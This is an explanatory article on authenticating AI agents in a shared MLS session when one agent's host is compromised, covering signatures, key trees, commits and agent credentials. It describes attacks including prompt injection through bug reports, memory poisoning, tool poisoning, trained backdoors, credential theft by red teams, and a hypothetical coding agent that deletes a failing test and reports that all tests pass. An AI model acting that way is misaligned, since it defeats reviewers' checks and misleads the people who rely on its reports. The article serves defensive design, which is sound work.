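# Authenticating AI agents in a shared session when a host is compromised

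## What does authenticating an AI agent involve, and what can an attacker change?

Authentication means checking an identity, as when a web browser checks that a server belongs to the site in the address bar. Computers authenticate each other mostly with cryptography, especially secret keys that only the rightful party should hold. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a company database. Several agents can work on one job in a session, which is a continuing exchange of requests, files and results among a defined set of agents, protected by shared keys. Each agent acts on what the others send, so it must be able to check which agents are in the session and which of them sent a given message.

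Engineers have had good authentication methods for decades. These methods assume that only the rightful owner controls the machine holding the secret key. That assumption is less safe for agents, because they take in text from strangers, run commands and often keep passwords for other services on the same disk as the key.

In this example, eight agents, A to H, prepare a software release together. A plans the work and hands out tasks, B sorts bug reports, and C writes tests. D is the coding agent: it edits the source code, runs commands to try out its changes, and sends patches to the others. E reviews the patches, F runs the full test suite, G builds the package, and H publishes it. An attacker then gets into the machine D runs on. D is an attractive target because it has to run commands to do its job and its code ends up on customers' computers.

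### The parts of an agent

D's behaviour depends on several parts that an attacker could change separately. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The instructions are text from D's operator describing the job, and the memory is text that D has kept from earlier work. The harness is a program around the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, defines it as the software that manages everything except the model's reasoning. D also has tools and a manifest, which lists the tools D may call, with their descriptions, versions and permissions. All of this runs on a host, which is the machine with its operating system and supporting software. The host also holds D's keys.

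The model itself never opens a file or a network connection. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, describes the loop in which the harness calls tools for the model. The harness sends the model the task, the instructions and the tool descriptions. The model returns output that selects a tool. The harness calls the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the process until the task is done. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

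The weights may sit on another company's servers. This is usually the case with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people install on their own machines. Its setup includes connecting it to an outside model provider, as Cruz describes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the provider receives every message, even in the program's private mode. If D is built like this, an attacker on D's host cannot alter the weights, but can rewrite everything that travels to and from the model. D's operator cannot inspect the weights, and the provider could replace them without changing any file on D's host. Kasselman and colleagues assign the identity to the program that calls the model and treat the model as an outside service, so D's key identifies D's harness, not the weights.

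### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a very different string, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. If G knows the hash of D's patch, G can check that it has received exactly that patch. The hash alone doesn't show who sent the patch, because an attacker who swaps the patch can compute a new hash too.

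Public-key cryptography fills that gap. D generates a private key, essentially a very large random number, and computes from it a public key that everyone may see. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign a patch, D uses the private key and the patch's hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can run a check that succeeds only if that exact patch was signed with the matching private key. An old signature stays valid, however, so an attacker could record a signed order to publish and send it again next month. Protocols counter such replays by including data that is new each time in the signed message. The signed tokens that Kasselman and colleagues recommend carry an intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier.

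A public key is only a number, so E needs a way to tell whose it is. A certificate is a credential that links a public key to a name and is signed by an issuer E already trusts. E checks the issuer's signature, then has D sign something new to show that D's end of the connection has the private key, not just a copy of the certificate. Many agents instead rely on API keys, which are passwords for software and admit anyone who presents them. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they carry no identity, tend to be long-lived and are awkward to replace.

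Signatures do not hide anything. For secrecy, two agents need a shared key that an eavesdropper lacks, and key agreement lets them create one over an open line. A toy version of the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, uses the public numbers 5 and 23:

- D picks a secret 6, raises 5 to the power 6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
- E picks a secret 7, does the same and sends 17.
- D raises 17 to the power 6, E raises 8 to the power 7, and both get the remainder 12.

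An eavesdropper sees 8 and 17 but neither secret. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers can't feasibly work out the shared result from the ones the eavesdropper sees. An attacker who can alter traffic could still run one exchange with D and another with E, then read every message while passing it between them. D and E prevent this by signing the numbers they send.

### Four claims about one message

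Suppose D sends E a patch with the note "fixes the login bug, all tests pass", and the signature checks out. E might take any of four claims from this:

1. This key signed the message.
2. This named agent holds the key.
3. This software produced the message.
4. The message is true, or safe to act on.

The mathematics shows only that this key signed the message. To conclude that only D holds the key, we must also trust that the issuer linked it to the right agent and that nobody has copied it since. A certificate records the issuer's judgement on the day of issue, so it looks the same even if someone later steals the key.

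An ordinary certificate contains no information about the agent's software. But Kasselman and colleagues let an issuer examine the agent before granting a credential, for instance by checking hashes of its program files, and they want credentials to be short-lived so that the examination is repeated. Between examinations, the software can change while the key stays the same. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs hashes of what a machine has loaded so that a remote party can assess the machine, aims to shorten that interval. If a provider hosts D's weights, evidence about D's host does not cover them.

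Authentication also doesn't establish whether a message is true or safe. D could be running exactly the approved software and still delete the one test that failed, then report that all tests pass. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises one organisation's agent and plants false but plausible data in its output. A second organisation's agent trusts the sender and makes a serious decision based on that data. Because the organisations keep separate logs, the second has trouble tracing the cause. The paper also cites work on a multi-agent coding system in which a rogue assistant inserted dangerous code bit by bit, relying on the reviewing agent's trust. D and E have the same relationship as that assistant and reviewer. E is better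 protected by running the tests itself, because that check works regardless of who sent the patch.

### The attacker's powers, from weakest to strongest

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Its three positions are an outsider, a user with limited rights, and someone in the supply chain who can tamper with models or tools. None of these quite covers someone who already runs code on the agent's machine, so the scale here ranks attackers by what they can change. The ranking is rough because someone who can alter a model at its source may have no access to D's network.

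An attacker who controls the network can read, delay, drop, repeat and alter traffic between the agents. Designers of cryptographic protocols commonly assume such an attacker. Encryption hides the contents of messages and signatures expose any alteration, so the attacker can still block or delay messages but cannot forge them.

An attacker can feed D hostile text without access to its machine. The attacker files a bug report containing instructions, B passes it on, and D's model follows them as though they came from the operator. D then signs a harmful patch with its own key. This is prompt injection, and it works because the system lacks a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The text can also remain in memory and take effect in a later session. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted entries in agents' memories using only ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success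 rate.

An attacker can do more by changing a tool, because tools run code as well as return text to the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats a compromised tool as two threats. A doctored test runner could report success regardless of what D writes. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the tool's description, which the model receives.

An attacker who copies D's keys once, for example from a backup, can sign as D from any machine while D keeps working and notices nothing. Post-compromise security concerns whether D can later shut the attacker out by changing keys.

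Replacing keys does not repair altered weights, which is a reason to rank altered weights higher. Chu describes dormant payloads, which are behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only in response to a particular trigger, perhaps after thousands of sessions. These payloads leave no trace in the agent's memory. Chu also cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove such behaviours.

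An attacker who continuously controls the host has most of the other attacker capabilities as well. They can read keys from memory, swap tools, edit instructions, and filter what the model receives and what the harness does with its answers. Some hardware stores keys that can't be exported, so the attacker can't copy them but can keep requesting signatures for as long as they control the host.

An attacker can control the network, supply hostile text, change a tool or alter the weights without touching the keys. For each power an attacker might have, the table shows which claims E can still infer from a valid signature alone. In the table, "software" includes weights and tools.

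| Attacker's power | D's private key | What a valid signature still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the network | Untouched | D's key signed; D holds the key; the expected software produced the message |
| Feeds D hostile text | Untouched, if the model cannot reach it | D's key signed; D holds the key; the expected software produced the message |
| Changes a tool | Untouched, if the tool cannot reach it | D's key signed; D holds the key |
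| Copies keys once | Copied | D's key signed |
| Alters the weights | Untouched, if the model cannot reach it | D's key signed; D holds the key |
| Controls the host continuously | At the attacker's disposal | D's key signed |

No row supports the claim that the message is true or safe, and neither would a row for a healthy D.

### Secrets and code execution on real hosts

Much depends on whether the model can reach the key. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any credential, but many operators have done so. In early 2026 people put OpenClaw on the open internet in large numbers. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 reachable installations in the first 24 hours of scanning, 35.4% of them flagged as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*,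 which covers the same firm's scan, reports that 63% were vulnerable, a figure hard to reconcile with the first, and that an outsider could run commands and take over the host on 12,812. By August the reported totals had reached 500,000 reachable and 15,000 directly exploitable, according to *ASTELD* (2026). Not all reachable installations are open, since newer versions require a password or token, although Cruz found that the single letter "a" was enough. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly needed no password for one control panel, and obtained Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens and Slack signing secrets from it, according to Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026). OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to treat access to the disk as the trust boundary. Help Net Security reported that version 2.0 stops network installations that lack authentication. Keeping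 credentials out of plaintext files is optional, according to OpenClaw's documentation, and the agent can read any that remain in files it can access.

Security testers have deliberately obtained the same secrets. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of work by its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, on agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. Four failures recurred: no control over who could use the agent, tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, no limits on outgoing connections, and secrets in plaintext. Sometimes the testers got a command line on the agent's machine just by asking the agent to write and run a Python script. They found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables. Where they could not open a direct connection, they often got the agent to reveal the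 secrets in the chat. NVIDIA gives no counts, so the post doesn't show how often agents fail in these ways. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 205 test cases on six related systems. Attempts to get credentials succeeded 85.71% of the time against QClaw, Tencent's version, and 28.57% against OpenClaw running the model Kimi-K2.5. These rates match 6/7 and 2/7, so the number of credential tests was probably small. The secrets in these reports were mostly passwords and tokens for outside services, but the same commands could read a signing key stored in an ordinary file on D's disk.

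## How can agents that join and leave share one cryptographic session?

Diffie–Hellman gives D and E one shared key. A session of eight agents needs more than that, because each agent must read what the other seven send and the membership keeps changing. A may bring in a second tester, F may crash and come back with new keys, and the operator may remove D. After each change, the current members need keys that any departed agent lacks, and they all need the same membership list.

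One option is a separate encrypted channel for each pair of agents. Eight agents make 28 pairs, an agent has to encrypt every message seven times, and nothing ensures that the agents agree on who is in the group. A common alternative is sender keys, where each member makes a key for its own messages and sends it to the others over pairwise channels. This takes little work until someone steals the keys. An attacker who copies D's memory gets all eight sender keys, so each of the eight agents must send a new key to the seven others, which takes 56 deliveries. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* that the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. In MLS, which the IETF published as the standard RFC 9420, the work of updating keys grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

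MLS was designed with human chat in mind. It calls a session a group and the members clients, and it defines a client by the cryptographic keys the client holds. An agent's harness can therefore be a client as easily as a phone app can. SLIM, a messaging protocol for agents, and a profile of the A2A agent protocol both build on MLS.

### Joining

Before the session starts, each agent publishes a KeyPackage, a signed object that lets others add the agent while it is offline. It lists the protocol version and algorithms the agent supports and includes a public key, the init key, which others use to encrypt the invitation. It also contains a leaf node, which becomes the agent's entry in the membership. D's leaf node holds a public encryption key, a public signature key, a credential linking the signature key to D's name, and a validity period. Reusing a KeyPackage can lead to replay attacks,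 so D publishes a batch and others use each one once.

A creates the session as a group of one in epoch 0. It downloads the other seven KeyPackages, checks each credential, and issues a commit that adds all seven. It also sends the newcomers a Welcome message containing the secrets of the new epoch, encrypted to their init keys. Each newcomer verifies the membership itself by checking A's signature, validating the credential and signature in every leaf, and comparing a hash of the whole membership with the one A signed. It can then read messages from the new epoch onward, but not from earlier epochs.

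An agent can also add itself by an external commit, if a member has published the public data of the current epoch. A restarted agent could return this way without waiting for an invitation. But in a session that accepts external commits, an attacker who has only D's signature key can join as D and remove the real D in the same message. Barnes and colleagues suggest that applications either forbid this replacement or also require a secret from an earlier epoch.

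### Proposals and commits

Members change the session by making proposals. An Add proposal contains a newcomer's KeyPackage, an Update proposal contains a new leaf node for its sender, and a Remove proposal contains the position of the member to evict. A proposal takes effect only when a member issues a commit that lists it and starts the next epoch. One commit can cover several proposals, so A could remove D and add a replacement together. A member that has seen a valid proposal must commit before it sends ordinary data, which keeps new work from reaching an agent whose removal is pending. No member can commit its own removal, so an agent that wants to leave has to ask the others to do it.

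MLS has no built-in rule about who may do any of this, so the protocol alone would not stop a compromised D from evicting E, the reviewer, and adding an accomplice. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) leaves such rules to the application, which must give every member the same rules so that they all reject the same commits. Some agent protocols allow only one designated member to commit, which in the release team would naturally be A.

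### The key tree

A commit has to deliver a fresh secret to every agent that stays and to no one else. MLS does this with a binary tree in which every agent has a leaf and every node above the leaves can have its own key pair.

```
                     root
               /              \
          ABCD                  EFGH
         /    \                /    \
       AB      CD            EF      GH
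      /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D        E    F  G    H
```

Every member has all the public keys. Only the agents below a node may hold its private key, so D holds the private keys for its own leaf, CD, ABCD and the root, but not for AB. Encrypting once to EFGH's public key reaches the four agents below it.

Suppose an attacker has copied D's keys once and D wants to replace them. D issues a commit with an empty list of proposals, in these steps:

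1. D generates a new key pair for its leaf.
2. D picks a random secret s₀ for CD. It applies a one-way function to get s₁ for ABCD, and applies the function again to get s₂ for the root. Anyone with s₁ can compute s₂ but not s₀.
3. D derives a new key pair for each of the three nodes from that node's secret.
4. D encrypts s₀ to C, s₁ to AB and s₂ to EFGH.
5. D signs and sends the commit, with the new public keys and the three ciphertexts.

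C decrypts s₀ and computes s₁ and s₂. A and B decrypt s₁ and compute s₂, while E, F, G and H decrypt s₂. All eight agents then apply the function once more to get s₃, the commit secret, from which they derive the new epoch's keys. Each recipient also checks that the key pairs it derived match the public keys D sent. D did not encrypt anything to a key it previously held, so the stolen private keys cannot decrypt any of the three ciphertexts.

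D made three encryptions instead of the seven needed to send a secret to each agent separately. In a full tree of N agents, this method takes log₂ N encryptions instead of N − 1. Saving four short encryptions hardly matters for a team of eight, but 1,024 agents need 10 encryptions instead of 1,023.

Small teams benefit more from the tree's other use, removing one member. When A removes D, every remaining agent first blanks D's leaf and the three nodes above it, deleting their keys, because D held all four private keys. A then makes new keys for its own leaf, AB, ABCD and the root, and encrypts the new secrets to B, C and EFGH. A uses C's own leaf key because CD is now blank. D may still receive the commit and learn that it was removed, but it can't decrypt any of the ciphertexts. Removal ends D's access to the session's future keys but doesn't revoke its passwords or tokens for other services.

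### Why blank nodes raise the cost

A blank node has no public key, so a committer has to encrypt separately to each of the nearest nodes below it that have one. This adds the most work at the start of a session. If A creates the session by adding everyone in one commit with new keys along A's path, that commit fills AB, ABCD and the root, and leaves the other four parent nodes blank. The table shows the session's next commits.

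| Commit, in order | Encrypts to | Encryptions |
|---|---|---|
| A refreshes its keys | B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 7 |
| E refreshes its keys | F, G, H, ABCD | 4 |
| D refreshes its keys | C, AB, EFGH | 3 |
| G refreshes its keys | H, EF, ABCD | 3 |

A's first refresh takes as many encryptions as pairwise distribution. After G's commit, every node has a key, and any agent can commit with three encryptions. The Stack's *RFC 9420 aka Messaging Layer Security (MLS)*, an overview from a team that helped design the protocol, therefore describes the work as logarithmic only "after a short warm-up period".

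Blanks can return later if F sends an Update proposal instead of issuing its own commit. The others then replace F's leaf and blank EF, EFGH and the root, because an attacker might have F's old keys. When A commits the proposal, it has to make five encryptions, to B, CD, E, F and GH. If F had issued its own commit, it would have needed three encryptions and left no blanks.

The number of encryptions needed to remove an agent depends on who commits the removal. If A removes D, A makes three encryptions, and the same commit refills ABCD. If E removes D, ABCD stays blank and E has to encrypt to F, GH, AB and C. Each commit by an agent in the right half then takes four encryptions until A, B or C commits.

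Adding an agent can have a similar effect. A commit that only adds members may leave out the new path keys, so the newcomer lacks the private keys of the nodes above it. Until somebody refreshes those nodes, a committer who encrypts to one of them must also encrypt to the newcomer separately. These effects matter little for eight agents, but in a session with thousands of agents constantly joining and leaving, commits would probably need more than a logarithmic number of encryptions much of the time.

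### From the commit secret to the keys of an epoch

The key schedule is the chain of calculations that turns the commit secret into working keys. It uses two functions. Extract mixes two secrets into one, and Expand derives a new secret from an old one, a label and some further data. Slightly simplified, the chain is:

```
joiner secret = Expand(Extract(init secret, commit secret), "joiner", group context)
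epoch secret  = Expand(Extract(joiner secret, pre-shared key), "epoch", group context)
```

The init secret comes from the previous epoch. The pre-shared key is an optional secret from the application. If there is none, a string of zeros takes its place.

After D is removed, it still has the old epoch's init secret, but it can't compute the new epoch secret without the commit secret. An outsider who learned the commit secret couldn't compute it either without the init secret. A newcomer can compute the epoch secret using the joiner secret in its Welcome message, but it can't work backwards to the init secret or the earlier epoch.

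Members derive more secrets from the epoch secret, each under its own label. One becomes the init secret of the next epoch. Another lets other protocols derive keys from the session. A third lets every member compute a chain of single-use message encryption keys for each sender, so D's fifth message in an epoch uses the fifth key in D's chain.

Forward secrecy requires members to delete each key, and the secrets they derived it from, as soon as they have used it. Because all members can compute the same message keys, one member that keeps old keys weakens the protection of everyone's past messages. This could easily happen if an agent's host takes routine snapshots of its memory.

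### Agreement on membership and history

The group context is a short record of the session's state that every member computes for itself. It contains the session's identifier, the epoch number, the algorithms in use, any extensions and two hashes. The tree hash covers the entire tree, including each member's keys and credential. The transcript hash covers every commit since the session began and, indirectly, the proposals those commits applied.

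Members update the transcript hash at each commit, in two stages:

```
confirmed hash (new) = Hash(interim hash (old), new commit with its signature)
interim hash (new)   = Hash(confirmed hash (new), confirmation tag)
```

The confirmation tag is a message authentication code, a checksum that only holders of a secret key can compute or check. The committer computes it over the new confirmed hash with a key derived from the new epoch secret, and sends it with the commit.

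Suppose E's copy of the tree wrongly contains a ninth agent, X. E's tree hash then differs from everyone else's, and so does its group context. Because the group context goes into the key schedule, E derives a different epoch secret. The tag E computes doesn't match the one A sent, so E rejects the commit. Agents that accept the same commit therefore have the same members, the same public keys and the same sequence of earlier changes.

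This agreement has two gaps that matter for a team of agents. First, a server that relays the messages could show one commit to A, B, C and D and a different one to the rest, leaving each group consistent within itself. Beurdouche and colleagues note that members can detect such a split only by making a comparison over another channel. MLS provides a value for them to compare, the epoch authenticator, which is the same for all members who share an epoch.

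The transcript hash also leaves out ordinary messages, so E and F can have identical group contexts even if only E has received D's latest patch. A counter in each encrypted message reveals gaps in one sender's messages, but MLS does not fix the order of messages from different senders. That could hurt the release team if E approves a build, F reports a failed test, and H receives the approval last. In *Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an MLS extension under which members agree on both the content and the order of selected messages. They built it for moderators' decisions and votes in encrypted chats, but the release team could use it for approvals.

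### Which member sent a message

If E can decrypt a message, the sender had the session's keys. All eight agents have those keys and can compute the message keys in D's chain. Decryption alone therefore shows only that the message came from a member or from an attacker who has stolen a member's session keys.

The signature identifies which member sent a message. Every sender signs with the private key that matches the signature key in its leaf, and E checks the signature with that leaf's key. The signed data include the group context, so nobody can reuse D's signature in another session or epoch. An attacker who has the session keys but not D's private signature key can read D's messages but cannot write new ones in D's name.

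However, a member can resend D's genuine messages within a single epoch, because the signature does not cover the message counter. B could take D's signed note "all tests pass", encrypt it again under a later key in D's chain, and send it as though D had just repeated it after a new patch. Beurdouche and colleagues leave the remedy to the application, which can put a unique identifier inside the signed part of each message.

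### What the two services can do if they turn malicious

MLS relies on two services outside the group. The delivery service stores KeyPackages and relays messages. The authentication service issues credentials and lets members check them. A company's certificate authority and the checking code in each agent would together count as an authentication service, which need not be a server. Barnes and colleagues assume that the authentication service is trustworthy and the delivery service largely is not.

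A malicious delivery service can't read messages, forge them or add itself to the session, but it can delay or drop them. It can cut one agent off, and the others may be unable to tell this from a network fault. It can also hand out old KeyPackages, and where it settles conflicts between commits, it can always rule against D's. If it works with someone who has stolen D's keys, it could suppress the commit that would lock the thief out.

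A malicious authentication service does more damage, because it can certify an attacker's key as belonging to D. The attacker can then join new sessions as D, and perhaps existing ones too, as if D's operator had started a second copy. Every check in MLS would succeed. Key transparency, a public log of all keys issued for each name, would at least let D's operator discover the false key afterwards. MLS also permits a "basic" credential, which only states a name. With basic credentials, members have to verify identities some other way, and a dishonest delivery service can swap keys more easily.

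The two services may run on the same server, in which case one break-in would give an attacker the powers of both. The release team can rely more on the trust assumption in MLS if a different party, or at least a different machine, issues the credentials.

### Two commits in one epoch

Suppose that in epoch 12, A commits a change that removes D while B commits one that adds a second tester. Each commit leads to a different epoch 13 with its own keys. If some agents apply A's commit and others apply B's, the session splits into two groups that cannot read each other's messages, and D is still a member of one of them. The agents must all choose the same commit, and the agent whose commit was not chosen must rebuild it from the new epoch.

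Beurdouche and colleagues describe two ways to choose between competing commits. In the first, the delivery service puts commits in order, and each agent applies the first valid one for an epoch and ignores the rest. B sends its commit to the service but waits to apply it, or to send the new tester's Welcome, until the service returns that commit as the first valid one. Without a central service to set the order, agents use a fixed rule to choose. They can wait briefly for competing commits before applying one, or apply one immediately and keep the old state in case they must switch. Keeping old states weakens forward secrecy, so agents have to delete them soon.

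If only A may commit, honest agents never make conflicting commits. But nobody can remove D while A is down, and an attacker who takes over A controls the membership.

A compromised member can also split the session on purpose. D could send a commit that encrypts the correct secrets to C and AB but garbage to EFGH. A, B and C would find nothing wrong and move to the new epoch, while E, F, G and H would fail to process the commit and drop out. Barnes and colleagues suggest that members treat a commit as final only after one agent from each subtree has acknowledged it. D's commit would need three acknowledgements: one from C, one from A or B, and one from E, F, G or H. MLS doesn't include this check, so the application would have to add it.

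### Proofs and their assumptions

Beurdouche and colleagues set out what MLS should guarantee against an attacker who controls the entire network. Only current members can read a message, no member can pass as another, and all members agree on the membership. The protocol should also provide forward secrecy and post-compromise security. These guarantees depend on several conditions:

- The authentication service certifies only the right keys.
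- Honest members follow the specification, including its rules on deleting keys.
- The encryption, hash and signature algorithms hold.
- For post-compromise security, the compromised member has replaced its keys and the others have processed the change. If the attacker has the signature key itself, the operator must also replace D's credential and invalidate the old one.

Cryptographers have analysed large parts of MLS, but mostly in drafts that predate the IETF's final standard. Beurdouche and colleagues list studies of drafts 7, 11 and 12, and others that treat single components, such as the key tree or the key schedule. The work on draft 12 is especially relevant to a compromised D because it contains the first formal definition of security against malicious insiders for this kind of protocol, and a proof for a key agreement protocol made from the core components of MLS. *ETK* (2026) analyses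 the final standard, including external commits and external proposals, which were a major addition to that version. It describes the earlier studies as partial and based on incomplete drafts.

A proof about the protocol doesn't cover mistakes in the code that implements it, or an attacker who operates D's harness through its normal functions. Someone who controls D's host can read what D reads and send what D can send without exploiting any flaw in MLS.

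### Elliptic curves and post-quantum suites

Each session uses one cipher suite, a fixed combination of algorithms. RFC 9420 defines seven, all of which use elliptic curves for both key agreement and signatures. Elliptic-curve cryptography works like the Diffie–Hellman example with 5 and 23, but replaces the arithmetic of remainders with operations on the points of a curve, which allows much shorter keys. The suite that every implementation must support uses Curve25519 for key agreement and Ed25519 for signatures. The others use the same curve or Curve448, P-256, P-384 or P-521. The algorithms that encrypt the messages, AES and ChaCha20, do not use elliptic curves.

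A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute an elliptic-curve private key from the public key. An attacker who had recorded a Welcome message and the later commits could then recover each epoch's secrets in turn and read the whole session. Forward secrecy would not prevent this, because the attacker could recompute the private keys that the agents had deleted. Signatures are less exposed, because a forgery made years later cannot change what E accepted at the time.

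None of the seven suites is post-quantum, meaning designed to withstand such a computer. *Messaging Layer Security*, a page of notes last updated in July 2025, quotes the charter of the IETF's MLS working group, which lists quantum resistance among its planned extensions. Adding a suite to the registry doesn't require a new version of the protocol. In the meantime, agents can mix in a pre-shared key established by a quantum-resistant method. That would keep the session's contents secret as long as the extra key stays secret, but the signatures would still rely on elliptic-curve cryptography.

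Agents can change a running session's cipher suite only by starting a new session. A member proposes a reinitialisation, and a commit then freezes the old session. One of the agents creates the new session with the same members and the new suite, and ties it to the old one with a secret that only the old members share. All eight agents must already support the new suite.

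## What ties a session member to a particular AI agent?

In an MLS session, a valid signature shows E only that the sender holds D's private key. The credential has to link that key to D. This link is harder to maintain for an agent than for a person, because anyone who can read an agent's files can copy the agent.

### Copying an agent together with its keys

D's operator could copy D's instructions, memory, harness and keys to a second machine and start a copy of D there. If a provider hosts the weights, the copy needs only D's API key to reach the same model. The copy then has D's name, signs with D's key and behaves like D. Operators have ordinary reasons to do this, such as handling more work or restoring an agent from a snapshot after a crash. An attacker can do it too, and can rewrite the instructions before starting the copy. A valid signature therefore doesn't show whether the message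 came from the original, the operator's copy or the attacker's copy.

An MLS session doesn't reliably expose a clone. If both copies of D send messages, they number them from the same starting point. E deletes each message key after use, so it can't decrypt a second message with the same number. But E may treat this failure as a network fault, and an attacker can avoid causing it by skipping to higher numbers or only listening.

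### Keys, platforms and owners as sources of identity

The simplest credential is a public key that also serves as a name. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder can create without a central registry, and the did:key type is little more than an encoded public key. Anyone can extract the key from the name and check a signature offline, even after the agent's operator has closed. A dishonest issuer can't attach a different key to the name. However, nobody can tell from the name who runs the agent, and D can't replace a stolen key without taking a new name.

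A platform can issue the identity instead. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software in data centres, gives each workload (a running piece of software) a name made of a trust domain, such as a company's build system, and a path, such as release/coder. In a typical deployment, D requests a credential from a service on its own host without presenting a password. The service identifies the calling process through the operating system, compares its user account, container image or program hash with rules the operator has registered, and then obtains a short-lived certificate for D. Kasselman and colleagues base their IETF draft on such workload identities. Their Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) covers identifiers, credentials, checks before issue, authorisation and monitoring.

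A thief who takes D's certificate and private key to another machine can use them until the certificate expires, but can't renew it, because the platform doesn't recognise the other machine. A thief who stays on D's host can keep renewing the certificate as D does. The name usually belongs to a service rather than to one process, so if the operator runs three copies of D under the same rule, all three get the same name, each with its own key.

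The third possible source is the agent's owner, the person or company responsible for it. The owner uses a certified key to sign a statement linking D's name to D's public key. Other agents can then trace D's messages to someone they can hold accountable. A clone of D has both D's key and the owner's signed statement, so it has to be limited by something else, such as a registry that the owner can update or a cap on the number of messages.

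### The A2A profile for MLS

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents find each other and exchange messages. In *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, Chapman (2026) proposes a way to run MLS sessions over A2A, using did:key names. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, but Chapman's company, Qwixl, has published an implementation and runs it in a small public network.

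Agents in this profile put each message in a signed envelope, which Chapman calls a Governed Object. The envelope contains a unique identifier, the signer's did:key name, the time of issue, the content, a declared purpose and, optionally, an expiry time. MLS also signs messages, but its signature is meant for the members of one session, whereas an auditor who never joined the session can check a Governed Object years later.

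Chapman's central rule is that A must extract the public key from D's did:key name and compare it, byte for byte, with the signature key in the MLS leaf. If they differ, A must reject the KeyPackage. The check is needed because the profile uses MLS's basic credential, a bare name, so an attacker could publish a KeyPackage with D's name and the attacker's own signature key. The KeyPackage's signature would still be valid, because the attacker made it with the private key that matches the key in the leaf.

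This check shows that the new member controls the key named in its credential. A still has to know that this name belongs to the coding agent it wants. If A got D's name from an invitation, Chapman requires A to compare it with the name in the KeyPackage it later downloads. Without this comparison, whoever controls the address in the invitation could substitute a different agent that has its own valid name. Linking the name to a person or company requires another credential, which the profile doesn't define.

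#### The six checks

Before H acts on a Governed Object, it must make six checks in order:

1. The object has the required structure.
2. The signature is valid for the name in the envelope.
3. If the object came through an MLS session, the name in the envelope is also the name of the member that sent it.
4. The object has not expired.
5. H has not already accepted an object with the same identifier from the same signer.
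6. H's own settings permit the declared purpose.

The third check stops an impersonation that needs no stolen key. Suppose E, the reviewer, approved a harmless patch last week and sent D the signed approval in a session between just the two of them. The attacker on D's host finds the approval and sends it to H in the release session. It passes H's signature check because E did sign it, and it passes the replay check because H has never seen it. If the approval hasn't expired and doesn't identify the patch, H could rely on it to publish malicious code. With the third check, H compares the signer, E, with the member that MLS identifies as the sender, D, and rejects the approval because they differ.

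The fifth check guards against a member resending E's genuine MLS messages within an epoch. The names match, so the third check succeeds, but H rejects the copy because it has already accepted an object with that identifier. H has to remember identifiers for at least as long as it accepts objects, or an old approval could become usable again.

Chapman warns that implementers can easily omit the third check. Qwixl's own software originally lacked it, along with the comparison of keys and the replay check, and Chapman found several of the omissions only by writing the specification. Tests derived from the specification then showed that when an object had both a lifetime in seconds and a fixed expiry date, the software ignored the lifetime. A sender could therefore keep a short-lived object valid by adding a distant date. The earlier of the two limits now applies.

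The software still has a weakness in how it handles membership changes. An optional rule lets only one designated member issue commits. Chapman requires receivers to check the sender's name on the outside of the message, but only recommends that they also check which member MLS authenticated as the commit's author. Qwixl's software has so far relied on the outer name. A compromised D might therefore issue its own commit, label it with A's name and get the others to accept it, unless the transport layer catches the false label.

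#### The cost of a single key

The same private key controls D's membership and signs its statements, so a thief who copies it can do both. Chapman presents this as a deliberate tradeoff in which the rule removes one kind of impersonation but makes a stolen key more damaging. The draft recommends using hardware that does not release private keys, where it is available.

A thief could also backdate signed statements, because the signer fills in the time of issue. An auditor couldn't tell a backdated statement from a genuine old one without some other record of when it appeared. Because D's name is its key, replacing the key means telling every other agent D's new name and updating every list of permitted agents.

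Separate keys would limit the harm if a thief got only one of them. For cipher suites that don't use Ed25519 signatures, Chapman sketches an arrangement in which D's identity key would sign a different session key. The draft doesn't yet define a format for that signature, so agents that need the binding have to use the Ed25519 suite and can't yet move to post-quantum signatures.

### Names and moderators in SLIM

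*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a messaging system from Cisco that can carry A2A and other agent protocols. The November 2026 version is also an individual draft. Routing nodes forward messages by name, and software at each agent manages sessions.

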